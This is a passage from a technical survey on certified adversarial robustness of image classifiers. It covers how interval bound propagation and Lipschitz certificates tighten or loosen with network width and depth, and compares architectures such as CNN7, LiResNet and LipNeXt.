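Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and the final 1 is a vector of ones. The formula is exact for balls so small that no neuron switches, and approximate for larger ones. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact computations on a three-layer MNIST network. The average error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

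IBP is exact when τ is 1. In a two-layer linear network, this requires that, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Non-negative weights meet this condition, as do some combinations of positive and negative weights. But if the network has d inputs and d outputs and no weights are zero, the signs of one row and one column of the combined matrix determine all the others. With d = 10, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. A network with exact IBP bounds can therefore represent far fewer functions and will probably classify less accurately.

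### Random weights: looser with width and much looser with depth

Before training, a network's weights are random. Mao and colleagues calculated the tightness of a two-layer linear network whose weights come from normal distributions centred on zero. Each input reaches each output along d paths, one through each hidden neuron, and every path has a random sign. In the real network these paths mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √d. IBP adds up their absolute values, and that total grows like d. The ratio of the two average box sizes is

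τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so IBP's box is on average 18 times too large.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. The proof groups the layers into pairs. Each pair multiplies tightness by at most τ(d), and any cancellation between pairs lowers it further by making the real box smaller. For seven layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the limit is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so IBP's average box is more than 5,000 times too large.

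Choosing smaller random weights doesn't improve tightness, because the scale of the weights multiplies both boxes equally. A popular way of initialising networks for certified training keeps IBP's boxes about the same size from layer to layer. This makes training more stable but doesn't change the tightness.

For two-layer ReLU networks, the result is the same apart from a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows, because about half of the neurons are off at any input and the network behaves like a linear one of half the width. At a width of 500, tightness is about 0.08. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, against a predicted 1.414. The depth theorem covers only linear networks, but in measurements on untrained ReLU networks, tightness also fell exponentially with depth.

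### How training tightens the bounds

These results, which seem to favour small, shallow networks, describe the kind of weights that IBP training starts from, which no one would deploy. IBP training minimises the usual classification loss with each margin replaced by IBP's lower bound on it, so a large box means a large loss. Shrinking all the weights would shrink both the box and the margin. A better way to reduce the loss is to make the paths agree in sign, so that less of the box comes from cancellations that IBP ignores.

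Mao and colleagues proved a version of this for deep linear networks. Small training steps that reduce the extra loss caused by the box never lower the tightness if tightness is the same for all input-output pairs and changes to the weights affect IBP's box sufficiently more strongly than they affect the smallest box.

The effect in real networks is enormous. Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on one four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10:

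| Training | Radius | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
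| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard multi-step attack. COLT is a certified training method that uses tighter bounds than IBP does. IBP-R adds a mild penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training. SABR finds an adversarial example and passes only a small box around it through the network. The certified accuracies were computed with complete verifiers, so a network can score well in the last column without tight IBP bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

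At 8/255, tightness is 0.007 after adversarial training and 0.977 after IBP training on the same architecture. If these local figures held out to the true radius, IBP would understate the adversarially trained network's radius by a factor of about 140 and the IBP-trained network's by 2%. However, the IBP-trained network is 27 points less accurate. At both radii, every gain in tightness comes with a loss of accuracy, as the restriction on signs would suggest.

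The radius used in training controls how much the bounds tighten. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer CIFAR-10 network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. As the radius grew, IBP training raised tightness steadily to 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed it. At radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the restriction on the weights lowered both certified and ordinary accuracy under IBP training. From 0.01 upwards, the tighter bounds more than made up for the restriction. With SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box and much less on the radius the network is meant to withstand.

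Training can also change how much of a network's robustness anyone can prove. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, with IBP and with a ten-step PGD attack. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, and certified accuracy using IBP alone. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs:

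| Radius | IBP training: certified | IBP training: attacked | PGD training: certified | PGD training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 29.02% | 29.43% | 0% | 40.14% |
| 16/255 | 21.62% | 21.72% | 0% | 21.13% |
| 24/255 | 16.56% | 16.73% | 0% | 15.14% |

For the IBP-trained networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by at most half a point, so their robust accuracy is known almost exactly. For the PGD-trained networks, it could lie anywhere in a range of up to 40 points. At 24/255 the ordering rule still shows that the IBP-trained networks are more robust on average. At 16/255 they are also ahead, but by less than the variation between runs. At 8/255 the PGD-trained networks are probably more robust, although IBP certifies none of their answers. The IBP-trained networks' lead at 24/255 comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 23.5% against 40.0% for the PGD-trained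 networks.

### Width and depth after training

Mao and colleagues next applied IBP training to CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at a radius of 2/255. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images, which shows how well each network could fit the task while keeping its bounds tight. Certified accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions. Tightness after training dropped rapidly up to seven layers and rose after that. Mao and colleagues take the rise as a sign that training had to restrict the deepest networks more heavily to limit the size of their boxes. However, the training schedule and initialisation came from earlier work on CNN7, so they may have suited seven layers better than thirteen.

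Widening a network loosens its interval bounds less than deepening it does. As CNN7 was widened from half to 16 times its usual width, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness slowly fell. Width probably has the smaller effect because, in networks with random weights, the bounds loosen with the square root of width but exponentially with depth, which leaves training less looseness to correct in a wider network than in a deeper one.

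A theorem gives another reason by showing that a layer wide enough to represent the data can still be too narrow for tight interval bounds. Suppose a linear network compresses a large image through k neurons and then reconstructs it. If the images vary in only k independent ways, the network can reconstruct each of them perfectly. But with k = 100, the smallest box containing the possible reconstructions is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and IBP's box is about 64 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input could copy each coordinate and leave the box unchanged.

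The gains also appear on test images, with a complete verifier in place of IBP:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard CNN7 | Wider CNN7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% (4×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% (2×) |
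| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% (2×) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% (2×) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% (2×) |

Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but with IBP training at 8/255 it fell by 0.19 points. Most of the gains are below half a point, yet they compare them to several years of progress in training methods, and support this by plotting methods from 2020 and 2023 on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. If this comparison is right, when a paper introduces a new training method together with a wider network, its whole improvement could come from the width.

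The effect can be much larger in networks that start out narrow. For a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. The wider network has higher certified accuracy despite its looser IBP bounds, so tightness cannot be used to rank architectures.

Higher certified accuracy does not necessarily mean a larger true radius. Mao and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work on robustness to attacks, in which extra width improved ordinary accuracy but made networks less stable under perturbation.

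This helps explain why CNN7 became the usual test network. It is deep enough to learn the task and shallow enough for IBP's boxes to stay manageable during training. De Palma and colleagues note that specialised initialisation and regularisation help limit the growth of the boxes on such shallow architectures. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls CNN7 the de facto standard for evaluating certified training.

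### Whether a ranking carries over to another network

Since training and architecture interact, one defence may beat another on CNN7 and lose to it elsewhere. The measurements of Mao and colleagues contain an apparent case. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is:

| Network | IBP-R | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer CNN | 62.0% | 57.7% |
| Standard CNN7 | 60.87% | 62.84% |
| CNN7, double width | 62.03% | 63.28% |

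IBP-R leads SABR by more than four points on the small four-layer network and trails it by about two on CNN7. The four-layer comparison is imperfect because the IBP-R result comes from an earlier paper, while Mao and colleagues trained the SABR network themselves. They also gave the verifier only 200 seconds per image, compared with 1,000 for the CNN7 results. More time or better tuning might have narrowed the gap on the small network.

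At 8/255, IBP and SABR training are nearly tied on the standard CNN7, with IBP ahead by 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. Doubling the width alone puts SABR ahead by almost a full point.

De Palma and colleagues offer a more dramatic example, along with an explanation of how it arises. They compared two ways of mixing the adversarial loss, which comes from an attack, with the loss computed by IBP. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the IBP part:

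MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

Exp-IBP loss = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

In earlier work on CNN7, Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP reached about the same certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues then tried both methods on PreActResNet18, a deeper network with skip connections, and tuned each to be as certifiable by IBP as possible on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Exp-IBP reached a certified accuracy of almost 20%, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero.

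Deep networks can have very large boxes before training, which makes their IBP loss very large too. At a radius of 24/255, the average IBP loss before training was about 11,000 on the five-layer CNN5, 870,000 on CNN7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on PreActResNet18. Suppose the IBP loss is 10¹⁶ and the adversarial loss is 2. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is about 10¹⁵, almost all of it from the IBP part, and training becomes unstable. Reducing α to one in a million still gives a loss of about 10¹⁰, yet once the IBP loss has fallen to 10, it contributes only 0.00001 and hardly affects training. Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 starts with a loss of about 74 and continues to respond as the boxes shrink. On a shallow network, where the IBP loss never gets so large, a single α can work throughout training for either formula.

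The two settings differed in training as well as depth. The PreActResNet18 runs used a short schedule of 30 passes through the data and no gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each training step. De Palma and colleagues name the lack of clipping, along with depth, as a major cause of instability. The methods therefore no longer tied when the network and training schedule changed together, but this comparison cannot establish how much the network alone contributed.

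A second set of runs used the same short schedule on all three networks. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Network | Exp-IBP | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67% | 15.83% |
| CNN7 | 14.50% | 16.03% |
| CNN5 | 15.26% | 15.28% |

PGD training leads by about two points on the deepest network and has no lead on the shallowest. This trend is only suggestive, because individual runs varied by about as much as some of the gaps. The figures don't depend on any certificate, so if the trend is real, part of the interaction between defence and architecture comes from the networks' robustness itself and would remain even if every certificate were exact.

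Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures more evenly by tuning the training separately for each one. They trained CNN5, CNN9 and narrow, standard and wide versions of CNN7 with four methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method they looked for the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, meaning models that no other model beat on both accuracy and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well with every method, which supports the case for width. But the standard CNN7 accounted for more than half of the best trade-offs for SABR, especially those with high certified accuracy, and the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP included one CNN5 model for each method. The best architecture therefore depended on the training method and on how much accuracy one was willing to give up. The experiment was preliminary, and its limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller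 networks.

The same paper shows how easily the effect of tuning can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. On the standard CNN7 at 2/255, SABR's original paper reported 79.24% accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, while Kaulen and colleagues found settings that gave 81.96% and 64.11%. The gain of 1.27 points in certified accuracy is almost three times the gain Mao and colleagues got by doubling the width. Some of it may be due to a different verifier. Kaulen and colleagues also chose their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and found that this inflates results. Still, a comparison of two architectures under one fixed training recipe may mostly measure which of them the recipe suits.

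Large differences between methods are more likely to hold when the network changes. After tuning on CNN7 at 2/255, the highest certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues list are 64.54% for MTL-IBP, 64.44% for SABR, 60.94% for CROWN-IBP and 55.99% for IBP. Doubling the width changed results by about one point at most, so it is unlikely to lift IBP above SABR but could easily reverse the order of SABR and MTL-IBP. At 8/255 all four methods lie between 34.4% and 35.4%, so a modest change to the network could produce almost any order.

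### When low tightness is enough

Mao and colleagues note that robustness does not generally require high tightness. At 2/255 on the four-layer network, COLT and IBP-R certify 60.7% and 62.0% of the test images with tightness of 0.009 and 0.033, while IBP training reaches a tightness of 0.803 and certifies only 51.3%. When they gradually shrank SABR's box on CNN7, both accuracy and certified accuracy improved until the box was 0.4 times its full size, at which point tightness fell below 0.5. One could conclude that IBP's trouble with width and depth is irrelevant to anyone who uses a better verifier.

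In the final proof, a complete verifier can recover much of what IBP loses, so a tightness of 0.03 does not mean that the reported radius is 30 times too small. But networks need to be tighter at larger radii. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R fall three to four points behind SABR and IBP training, whose networks have tightness above 0.9. Even at 2/255, COLT's network is about nine times as tight as the adversarially trained one, and IBP-R's is about 33 times as tight, so a little tightness may still be useful.

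A better verifier also cannot change the weights, because it is applied after training. With IBP, SABR or MTL-IBP, the looseness of the intervals influences which network training produces. MTL-IBP failed on PreActResNet18 during training, so a stronger verifier applied afterwards would still be working with the network produced by that training.

When IBP is used to compute the certified radius, the tightness of its bounds directly affects the result. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, used IBP to calculate average certified radii for CNN7 networks. They found that IBP training achieved about the same accuracy and average radius as SABR once they had tuned the weight of the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10 they considered radii up to 8.8/255. Near that radius the two methods also score alike under complete verifiers, and their tightness on the four-layer network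 was similar, at 0.977 for IBP training and 0.950 for SABR. At 2/255, tightness was 0.803 for IBP training and 0.182 for SABR, so ranking by IBP radius at that scale would penalise SABR's network much more heavily, even though a complete verifier certifies more of its answers.

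## Lipschitz certificates: weight norms, depth and networks built to be certifiable

A Lipschitz certificate gives a radius by dividing the margin at an input by an upper bound on how fast the margin can fall. The simplest version computes this bound once from the weights, after which each radius takes one forward pass, whereas interval bounds and linear relaxation have to follow a region through the network for every new image. In an ordinary network the bound usually becomes far too loose as layers are added, so researchers have designed architectures that keep it small at any depth. Width and depth then matter mainly because they affect what the network can learn under that restriction.

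### Margin divided by slope

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and let L be a number for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs, with l2 lengths on both sides. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant of the scores, and L may be any upper bound on it. If the input moves a distance D, the scores move by at most LD. The margin shrinks fastest when the winning score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which is LD/√2 each, so the margin loses at most √2 · LD. It cannot reach zero before D reaches

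certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, gives the version for other norms. When inputs and scores are both measured in the l-infinity norm, the √2 becomes 2. If L bounds the slope of the margin itself rather than that of the score vector, the extra factor disappears.

Rescaling all the scores leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and L change by the same factor. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for temperature scaling, the common correction of dividing a trained network's scores by a constant to make its stated confidence more accurate. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plot two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network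 with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. By the ordering rule, the second network is provably more robust at that image.

During training, though, the scale does matter, because the usual loss rewards large differences between scores and a small L keeps them small. Chiron and colleagues trained networks under different limits, and the one with L = 1 was much less accurate than the one with L = 32. People who fix L at 1 often divide the scores by a temperature inside the loss, which has the same effect as allowing a larger L, so two networks with a nominal L of 1 can have been trained under quite different constraints.

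The formula also shows exactly when this certificate is tight. On the straight line from the input to the nearest point where the answer changes, the margin falls to zero, so the margin equals the true radius times the average rate of fall. Dividing the true radius by the certified radius gives

approximation ratio = √2 · L / (average rate of fall along that line)

An architecture can make the ratio worse by raising L, or by making the network flatter than L permits.

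### The product of the layers' norms

The oldest choice of L is the product of the layers' operator norms. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the l2 norm, this is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1.

This product is a valid upper bound, but it is loose unless the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, in a network with two layers and no activation functions, the first layer might multiply only the first coordinate by 3, and the second layer only the second coordinate. Each layer has norm 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 3. The error compounds with depth, so for ten such pairs the product is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times too large.

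Weng and colleagues computed this bound for the MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. For a random wrong class, the average radii are:

| Layers | l-infinity radius | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.177 |

The l-infinity attack radii for these networks stay between 0.129 and 0.148. The ratio of attack radius to certified radius is therefore about 49 with two layers, about 2,000 with three and about 13,000 with four.

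The l-infinity column is so much worse because the operator norm for that distance is the largest row sum of absolute weights. In a wide layer with weights of both signs, this sum can be many times the largest singular value. Like IBP, the resulting bound does not account for cancellation between weights, but it also assigns every neuron the widest spread in the layer, so its radius is never larger than IBP's.

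In l2 the damage is smaller and does not change consistently with depth. The four-layer network has a larger radius than the three-layer one, and for the least likely class its product radius of 0.237 exceeds Fast-Lin's 0.207. Weight size probably contributes to this, since Weng and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each network. In their CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, going from five layers to six raises the l2 product radius more than threefold, from 0.0033 to 0.0108, while the attack radius falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Ranking these two networks by product radius would give the six-layer one a large lead that the attack results do not support.

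### Local bounds from the activation pattern

The product of the layers' weight norms bounds the network's slope over all inputs, but a certificate only needs a bound inside one ball. Within that ball, the slope is uncertain only because of unstable neurons, which can switch between active and inactive.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside Fast-Lin, uses this. It takes Fast-Lin's bounds l and u for each neuron and finds, for each input coordinate separately, the largest slope that any permitted on/off combination could produce. The norm of the vector of these slopes is a local L. The certificate is the smaller of the margin divided by L and the radius of the ball.

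The two-neuron network from the discussion of Fast-Lin makes a good comparison. Its margin is

2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and its true l-infinity radius at (0, 0) is 1. The product of the norms is 2 × 2 = 4, which gives a radius of 2/4 = ½. Fast-Lip finds a slope of at most 2 in x₁, when both neurons are on, and at most 1 in x₂, when only one is on. For l-infinity the slopes add up to 3, so the radius is 2/3, the same as Fast-Lin's. But the two worst cases need different activation patterns. No single pattern gives a total above 2, and an exact local constant would give the true radius of 1.

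Checking every pattern is infeasible in a large network, so Fast-Lip bounds each neuron's worst case separately. Its bound loosens with depth, as more neurons become unstable and their worst cases add up. On the MNIST networks above, its l-infinity radii are 0.0251, 0.0124 and 0.0026 for two, three and four layers. These are between ten and several hundred times the radii from the product of weight norms, but they fall almost tenfold from two layers to four, while Fast-Lin's fall less than fourfold. On the two-layer network, Fast-Lip certifies a larger l1 radius than Fast-Lin, 5.10 against 3.88. Which method certifies the larger radius therefore depends on the architecture and the norm.

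### Building the bound into the network

Another solution is to choose layers whose combined norm equals the product of their individual norms, such as orthogonal layers. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a hundred such layers have a combined norm of exactly 1. The two-neuron network illustrates this too. Its first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal one, and the product of its layers' l2 norms is √2 × √2 = 2, which gives the true l2 radius of 1. In l-infinity, the same bound is off by a factor of two for this network.

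Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the loss can push WᵀW towards the identity. This is simple but leaves the weights only nearly orthogonal.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix, for instance the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. Training then adjusts θ freely.
- The optimiser itself can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

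GloRo, a training method from 2021, does not fix L. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains that GloRo multiplies the layer norms in the usual way but treats the last layer separately for each pair of classes, which is tighter than using the general √2. It then adds an artificial class whose score is the highest that any rival could reach within the radius ε, according to the bound. If the artificial class has the highest score, the network has no certificate for that input. Training with the ordinary loss on this longer list of classes leads the network to keep the product of norms small relative to its margins.

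With L fixed at 1, adding layers can no longer inflate the bound, but the network can still be flatter than the bound allows. For example, if each of 30 layers passed on only 95% of a change in the direction that matters, the whole network would pass on about 21%, and the certified radius would be less than a quarter of the true one. ReLU causes losses like this because it discards any change in a negative input. Certifiable networks often use MinMax instead, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value and then the smaller, so that nothing is lost. Brau and colleagues describe two-class classifiers whose slope is exactly 1 near the boundary, for which the certificate equals the true distance.

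Architecture also determines which functions a network can represent under the constraint, and therefore how large its margins can become. Plain ReLU layers with constrained norms cannot represent even the absolute value function without reducing its slope. With skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, such networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with L = 1. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have proved such results only for functions with a single output. The question remains open for classifiers with multiple scores.

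### LiResNet and the depth comparisons of 2023

Skip connections made very deep ordinary networks trainable, but they loosen norm-product bounds. A standard residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is tight only if x and g(x) can change in the same direction. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If K is 1 and the two changes are perpendicular, the block stretches by √2, but the bound is 2. Over 18 such blocks, the product of the bounds overestimates the stretch by a factor of 512.

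Hu and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by making g a single convolution with no activation function inside. The block x + Conv(x) is then itself a convolution, so its norm can be estimated directly, and the activation comes afterwards. They called the result LiResNet and compared it with a plain convolutional network (ConvNet) and a conventional ResNet, using GloRo training and 256 channels throughout. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, accuracy and certified accuracy were:

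| Blocks | ConvNet | ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9% / 64.0% | 74.2% / 60.3% | 79.9% / 65.5% |
| 12 | 72.5% / 59.2% | 74.0% / 60.0% | 80.4% / 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 73.9% / 60.1% | 81.0% / 66.6% |

Adding depth lowered the ConvNet's certified accuracy, left the ResNet's unchanged and raised LiResNet's slightly. A ResNet block contains two convolutions, so equal numbers of blocks do not mean equal depth. On CIFAR-10, LiResNet stopped improving at about 30 blocks, with 66.9% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy peaked at 24 blocks and then fell slightly. Adding width helped more reliably. At 12 blocks, going from 64 to 512 channels raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.9%.

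The same paper shows how comparing methods across architectures can mislead. SLL, a rival layer with L = 1, had reached 65.8% certified accuracy in a network of 236 million parameters, about a point behind the best LiResNet trained on the same data. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their own 12-block, 512-channel layout, certified accuracy dropped to 59.5%, against 66.9% with LiResNet's layers. They concluded that SLL's earlier result owed more to the network's size than to its layers. The drop may also have occurred because their layout and training suited their own layers.

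Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by itself. The slope therefore has no upper limit, and the standard certificate gives a radius of zero however robust the model is. Hu and colleagues tried transformers with Lipschitz substitutes for attention and reached between 56.6% and 63.3% on CIFAR-10. They blamed the substitutes' loose bounds for these results. Brau and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

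### LipNeXt and scaling to billions of parameters

The largest networks of this type are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026). LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by moving along the set of orthogonal matrices during training. It has no convolutions because of a theorem in the paper. If a convolution acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the image edges, it preserves length only when its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, so LipNeXt instead shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and does all the mixing with the orthogonal matrices.

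On CIFAR-10, without extra training data, the paper lists these results for LipNeXt and earlier designs:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, width 1,024 | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
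| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller LipNeXt beats BRONet at all three radii with slightly fewer parameters, so size does not explain its lead. But the ranking changes with the radius, and AOL goes from last at 36/255 to first at 108/255. Even within LipNeXt, doubling the width adds two points at the smallest radius but subtracts 2.6 at the largest. Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset. A growing norm product cannot be the cause, since both versions have L = 1.

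They ran the scaling experiments on 400 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at an l2 radius of 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose steadily with width:

| Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

With the width fixed at 2,048, going from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128 layers gave 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2%, 26.9% and 26.8%. Depth helps up to about 64 layers and then stops helping. Both series add parameters as they go, so a third one held the total at a billion and traded depth against width:

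| Layers × width | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 × 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 16 × 5,792 | 29.2% |
| 32 × 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 64 × 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 128 × 2,048 | 28.9% |

The results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that 32 layers is the best depth for this budget. The network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in two of the series, at 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. Whatever the reason, this 2.1-point gap is larger than the 1.4-point spread across the fixed-budget series. A safer conclusion is that shape matters little at this size, at least compared with the number of parameters.

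On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for LiResNet. It has two billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as LiResNet, so the eight-point gain cannot be attributed to the new layers alone. Still, scaling to this size was itself the achievement, since earlier designs became too slow or numerically unstable to train as they grew.

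Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. They also raise the more basic concern that the certificates may be unsound. Many implementations estimate a layer's norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. The errors multiply across layers. If each of 36 layers is 1% too low, the certified radius comes out 44% too high. Flaws in GloRo's reference code had worse effects. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were plentiful within that distance. An unsound radius can exceed the true one, in which case even the ordering rule fails. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its value of L = 1 also depends on how well rounding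 errors are controlled.

### Real effects and effects on the bound

If a deeper network has a smaller Lipschitz radius, it may really be more fragile, or L may just be looser. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, argue that some of the effect is real. They prove that in a network with random normal weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of

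(√(inputs) + √(outputs)) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. This grows with width and exponentially with depth. But it is another upper bound built from layer norms, and it holds σ fixed. If the weights shrink as the layer widens, with σ = 1/√width, every layer of constant width contributes a factor of 2 and width drops out altogether. The theorem leaves open how the actual constant behaves, particularly after training.

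The experiments by Huang and colleagues are more informative because they need no certificate. They adversarially trained variants of WideResNet, a residual network whose blocks form three stages, on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They used an attack to search for the nearby input that changed the scores most per unit of distance, then averaged these slopes over the test images. Making the last stage narrower or shallower lowered the average slope and raised the share of images on which the attack could not change the prediction. The second finding matters because slopes depend on the scale of the scores.

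The effect depends on where the layers are. Of 125 ways to distribute depth over the three stages, the five most robust all had a last stage of one or three blocks, while the standard design with five blocks per stage came 45th. Narrowing the first stage lowered the slopes there but not in the network as a whole. At about the same size, a network with wide early stages and a narrow last stage kept 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for the standard shape. With another training method, the figures were 53.5% and 51.8%.

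A steeper network can still be more accurate under attack. Huang and colleagues scaled their preferred shape from 1 million to 68 million parameters. The smallest version had much gentler slopes and more stable predictions, but accuracy under a 20-step attack rose with size, from 50.9% to 55.4%, because the larger networks classified more images correctly before the attack.

To tell a real effect from a loose bound, one can compare the bound with other evidence on the same weights. Weng and colleagues' MNIST figures allow this for the product of norms. For the two-layer network, the attack shows that the average true radius is at most 0.129, so the product's approximation ratio is at most about 49. For the four-layer network, Fast-Lin proves an average radius of at least 0.0082, while the product gives 0.00001, or at most 0.000015 before rounding, so its ratio is at least about 550. The product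 is therefore more than ten times looser for the four-layer network than for the two-layer one, even if the attack missed the nearest adversarial examples.

A similar test compares two bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope found by a search is a lower bound, and the product of the weight norms is an upper bound. If only the upper bound rises with depth, it may just be getting looser. If the steepest slope near the test images also rises relative to the margin, the network is probably more fragile.

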